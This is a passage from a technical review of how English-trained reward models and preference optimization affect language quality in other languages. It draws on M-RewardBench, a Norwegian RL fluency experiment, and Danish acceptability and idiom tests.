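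The rest of M-RewardBench contains even less about language quality. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts that depend on features of English, such as requests for words that rhyme with "moon" or for corrections to an English sentence. This was sensible because such prompts don't translate, but it removed the questions most directly about language. Google Translate produced both answers in every remaining pair, so they probably sound about equally translated. MM-Eval's questions about the language itself mostly test knowledge of facts about it, which an evaluator could have without preferring well-written answers.

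### The preference inversions

The M-RewardBench paper also describes cases where a speaker of the target language disagreed with the English label. Some of its authors, native or expert speakers of Indonesian and Spanish, gave their own preferences on 50 randomly chosen items. The paper prints three Indonesian examples, and its discussion of limitations links such reversals to cultural preferences.

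All three are about when to refuse. One user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent at chess, another what happens to someone who deliberately takes many sleeping pills, and a third how to prepare valerian or kava root for anxiety. In each pair, one answer gives information and the other declines. (The paper's text presents these as disagreements between the speaker and the English label, while the table's caption presents them as disagreements between the speaker and a reward model.)

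Nothing in these examples depends on the Indonesian language, and two English speakers could easily have the same disagreements. In a larger check with native speakers, Gureja and colleagues attributed most disagreements to annotation errors, in which someone preferred a helpful but harmful answer on an item meant to reward refusal. The inversions are therefore weak evidence that English preferences conflict with Indonesian ones, and no evidence about grammar or style.

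### What optimization does to a quality the score ignores

If a reward model ignores idiom, training a policy on its scores doesn't have to make the policy less idiomatic. For the usual objective, the score minus a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing this expression for one answer, a, by the same expression for another, b, gives their relative odds:

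π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [π_SFT(a | x) / π_SFT(b | x)] · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β)

If the two answers have the same score, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A fine-tuned policy that writes the idiomatic version nine times as often as the stilted one will still do so after ideal training. Best-of-n selection also preserves this ratio, as long as idiomatic wording is unrelated to anything the score measures.

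The result changes considerably if the stilted version scores even slightly higher. With β = 0.1 and an advantage of 0.2 points, the last factor is e⁻² for the idiomatic answer, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 1.2 to 1, and the policy writes the idiomatic version 55% of the time instead of 90%. A bias towards long answers could be enough to cause this, even if the reward model has no preference about idiom, because *Jeg vil se deg neste gang* has twice as many words as *sees neste gang*.

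Real training only approximates this ideal. A policy could drift towards odd phrasing by chance, and the score would not correct it, though the KL penalty would limit the drift. Training on text from another source is a separate risk because the policy learns the style of that text directly. A reward model that ignores style won't filter out examples that sound translated.

### Fluency in Norwegian after reinforcement learning

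Samuel and colleagues tested how training affects fluency in Norwegian Bokmål, the more widely used of the two written forms of Norwegian. They started with NorMistral 11B, a base model with extra pretraining on Norwegian, and used 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Mistral Nemo 12B, a general-purpose model acting as judge, graded them and could compare them with an English reference answer. The judge's instructions covered qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not fluency.

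The experiment tests whether a policy stays fluent when its reward doesn't explicitly target fluency. That reward comes from a prompted judge, so the experiment doesn't test an English-trained classifier.

Five native speakers compared answers to 100 prompts on fluency alone. Counting ties as half, they preferred the trained policy to its own judge, Mistral Nemo, in 91.8% of comparisons, and to the same base model fine-tuned on machine-translated answers in 67.5%. In the second comparison, they found the two models equally fluent a third of the time, and most of the remaining difference came from occasional traces of translated wording.

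A policy can therefore write much better Norwegian than the model that grades it. But the speakers didn't compare the policy with its earlier version, so their ratings don't show how reinforcement learning affected its fluency. The evidence for that comes from an automatic scorer.

The scorer is a classifier reward model, built on NorMistral and trained on pairs of Norwegian sentences. Some pairs contrast a language learner's sentence with its correction, and others contrast a native sentence with a version machine-translated into English and back. When the speakers preferred one of two answers, the scorer agreed with their joint verdict 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than the individual speakers did (83.2%).

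In a long training run, the fluency score rose from 87.5% to about 93% within 50 steps and then stayed there. Samuel and colleagues attribute the rise to the policy losing a habit of replying in English, which it had picked up from the English conversations. The later stability is what the formula predicts for a quality that does not affect the reward. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.01), so the policy could have drifted towards stilted Norwegian if the judge had consistently scored it higher.

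The researchers repeated the training with seven other judges. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%, but the trained policies all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, and the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the policies' scores (0.07). The table shows results for four of the eight judges.

| Judge | Judge's fluency | Trained policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
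| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

The text used before reinforcement learning made more difference than the choice of judge. The policy initially fine-tuned on the 1,000 English conversations machine-translated into Norwegian finished at 91.0%, compared with 94.2% for the one fine-tuned on the English originals. That 3.2-point gap is larger than the whole spread across eight judges. Reinforcement learning evidently didn't remove all the awkwardness the policy had learned from a small amount of translated text.

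Fine-tuning directly on translated answers also lowered fluency as training went on. The size of the drop depended on the translation system, with final scores ranging from 85.7% for the best system to 68.2% for the weakest. Fluency therefore fell in these experiments because of the text the models imitated, not because of a trade-off between fluency and reward. Such a trade-off could still appear with a different reward model, a longer run or a policy that starts out less fluent.

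### Danish acceptability and idioms

*CroCo* used an English-trained reward model, and two of its Danish tests concern language quality. DaLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is acceptable Danish, and Talemåder tests knowledge of Danish idioms. The table gives EuroLLM's scores before and after training.

| Training | Acceptability (DaLA) | Idioms (Talemåder) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.2 | 57.7 |
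| DPO on English pairs | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO on Danish pairs | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| DPO on pairs from all seven languages | 51.4 | 57.6 |
| Fine-tuning on translated Danish answers | 37.6 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning on original and translated answers, all seven languages | 41.2 | 47.4 |

Acceptability rose slightly after DPO and fell sharply after fine-tuning on translations, while idiom scores hardly changed after DPO. This matches the Norwegian pattern, but the acceptability scores are limited evidence. The metric is macro F1, the average of separate scores for recognizing acceptable and unacceptable sentences. If half the sentences are acceptable, random guessing scores about 50 and a model that always gives the same answer scores about 33. EuroLLM was therefore close to random guessing both before and after DPO. The smaller policy, aya-3B, scored 33.6 under every kind of training, which suggests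 it gave the same answer to every sentence.

One version of DPO did lower EuroLLM's acceptability score, to 39.7. It wrote each prompt in the language of the rejected answer, which, as described earlier, can teach a policy to switch languages. The drop may reflect this language switching more than any loss of Danish grammar.

Both tests also measure recognition and knowledge, not the policy's own writing, which is what a user sees. A model can identify a phrase as wrong and still use it in an answer. *CroCo* has no human ratings of the policies' Danish, so its results don't show whether their answers became more or less natural.

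### Can the base model supply a sense of fluency?

A strong multilingual base model might make up for some of what the English pairs leave out. It learns in pretraining which Norwegian sentences are likely, so its hidden vectors probably distinguish natural text from awkward text. If the reward model learned from the English pairs to score awkward English lower, and the base model represents awkwardness similarly in both languages, the reward model would also score some awkward Norwegian lower.

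Several results fit this idea. The classifiers did well on hard Chinese translation pairs, though it is unclear how much those pairs differ in meaning and how much in style. The reward model that Dang and colleagues used usually ranked translated answers below untranslated ones, although the untranslated answers came from a more multilingual model and the reward model may not have been English-trained. The English-trained models may also have done poorly on Chinese chat partly because they score awkward translations lower.

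Other results count against a general preference for natural text. Zhou and colleagues found that answers less probable under the base model tended to receive higher scores, the opposite of what such a preference would produce. Whitehouse and colleagues' judge became worse at predicting native speakers' ratings of fluency, tone and local fit after training on English pairs alone. The Norwegian experiment also showed no sign that more fluent judges produce more fluent policies, but it was a weak test because the policies were already close to the top of the scale.

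Even a sense of clumsiness shared across languages would catch only some faults. It might help detect a scrambled sentence, and perhaps *kaffe kopp*, which is rare in edited Norwegian. It would help less in choosing between two equally common forms, such as the Turkish *sen* and *siz*.

The sentence pairs used to build the Norwegian fluency scorer could also test an English-trained reward model. The model would score each native sentence and its back-translated version as answers to the same prompt, ideally after speakers had confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. If the native sentence scored higher in about 50% of pairs, the model would be missing the difference, and a figure well below 50% would mean that it tends to score translated wording higher. In either case, a developer could add the fluency scorer's output to the reward. Building the scorer requires corrected learner essays,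 ordinary native text and a translation system, but no new preference judgments of chat answers.
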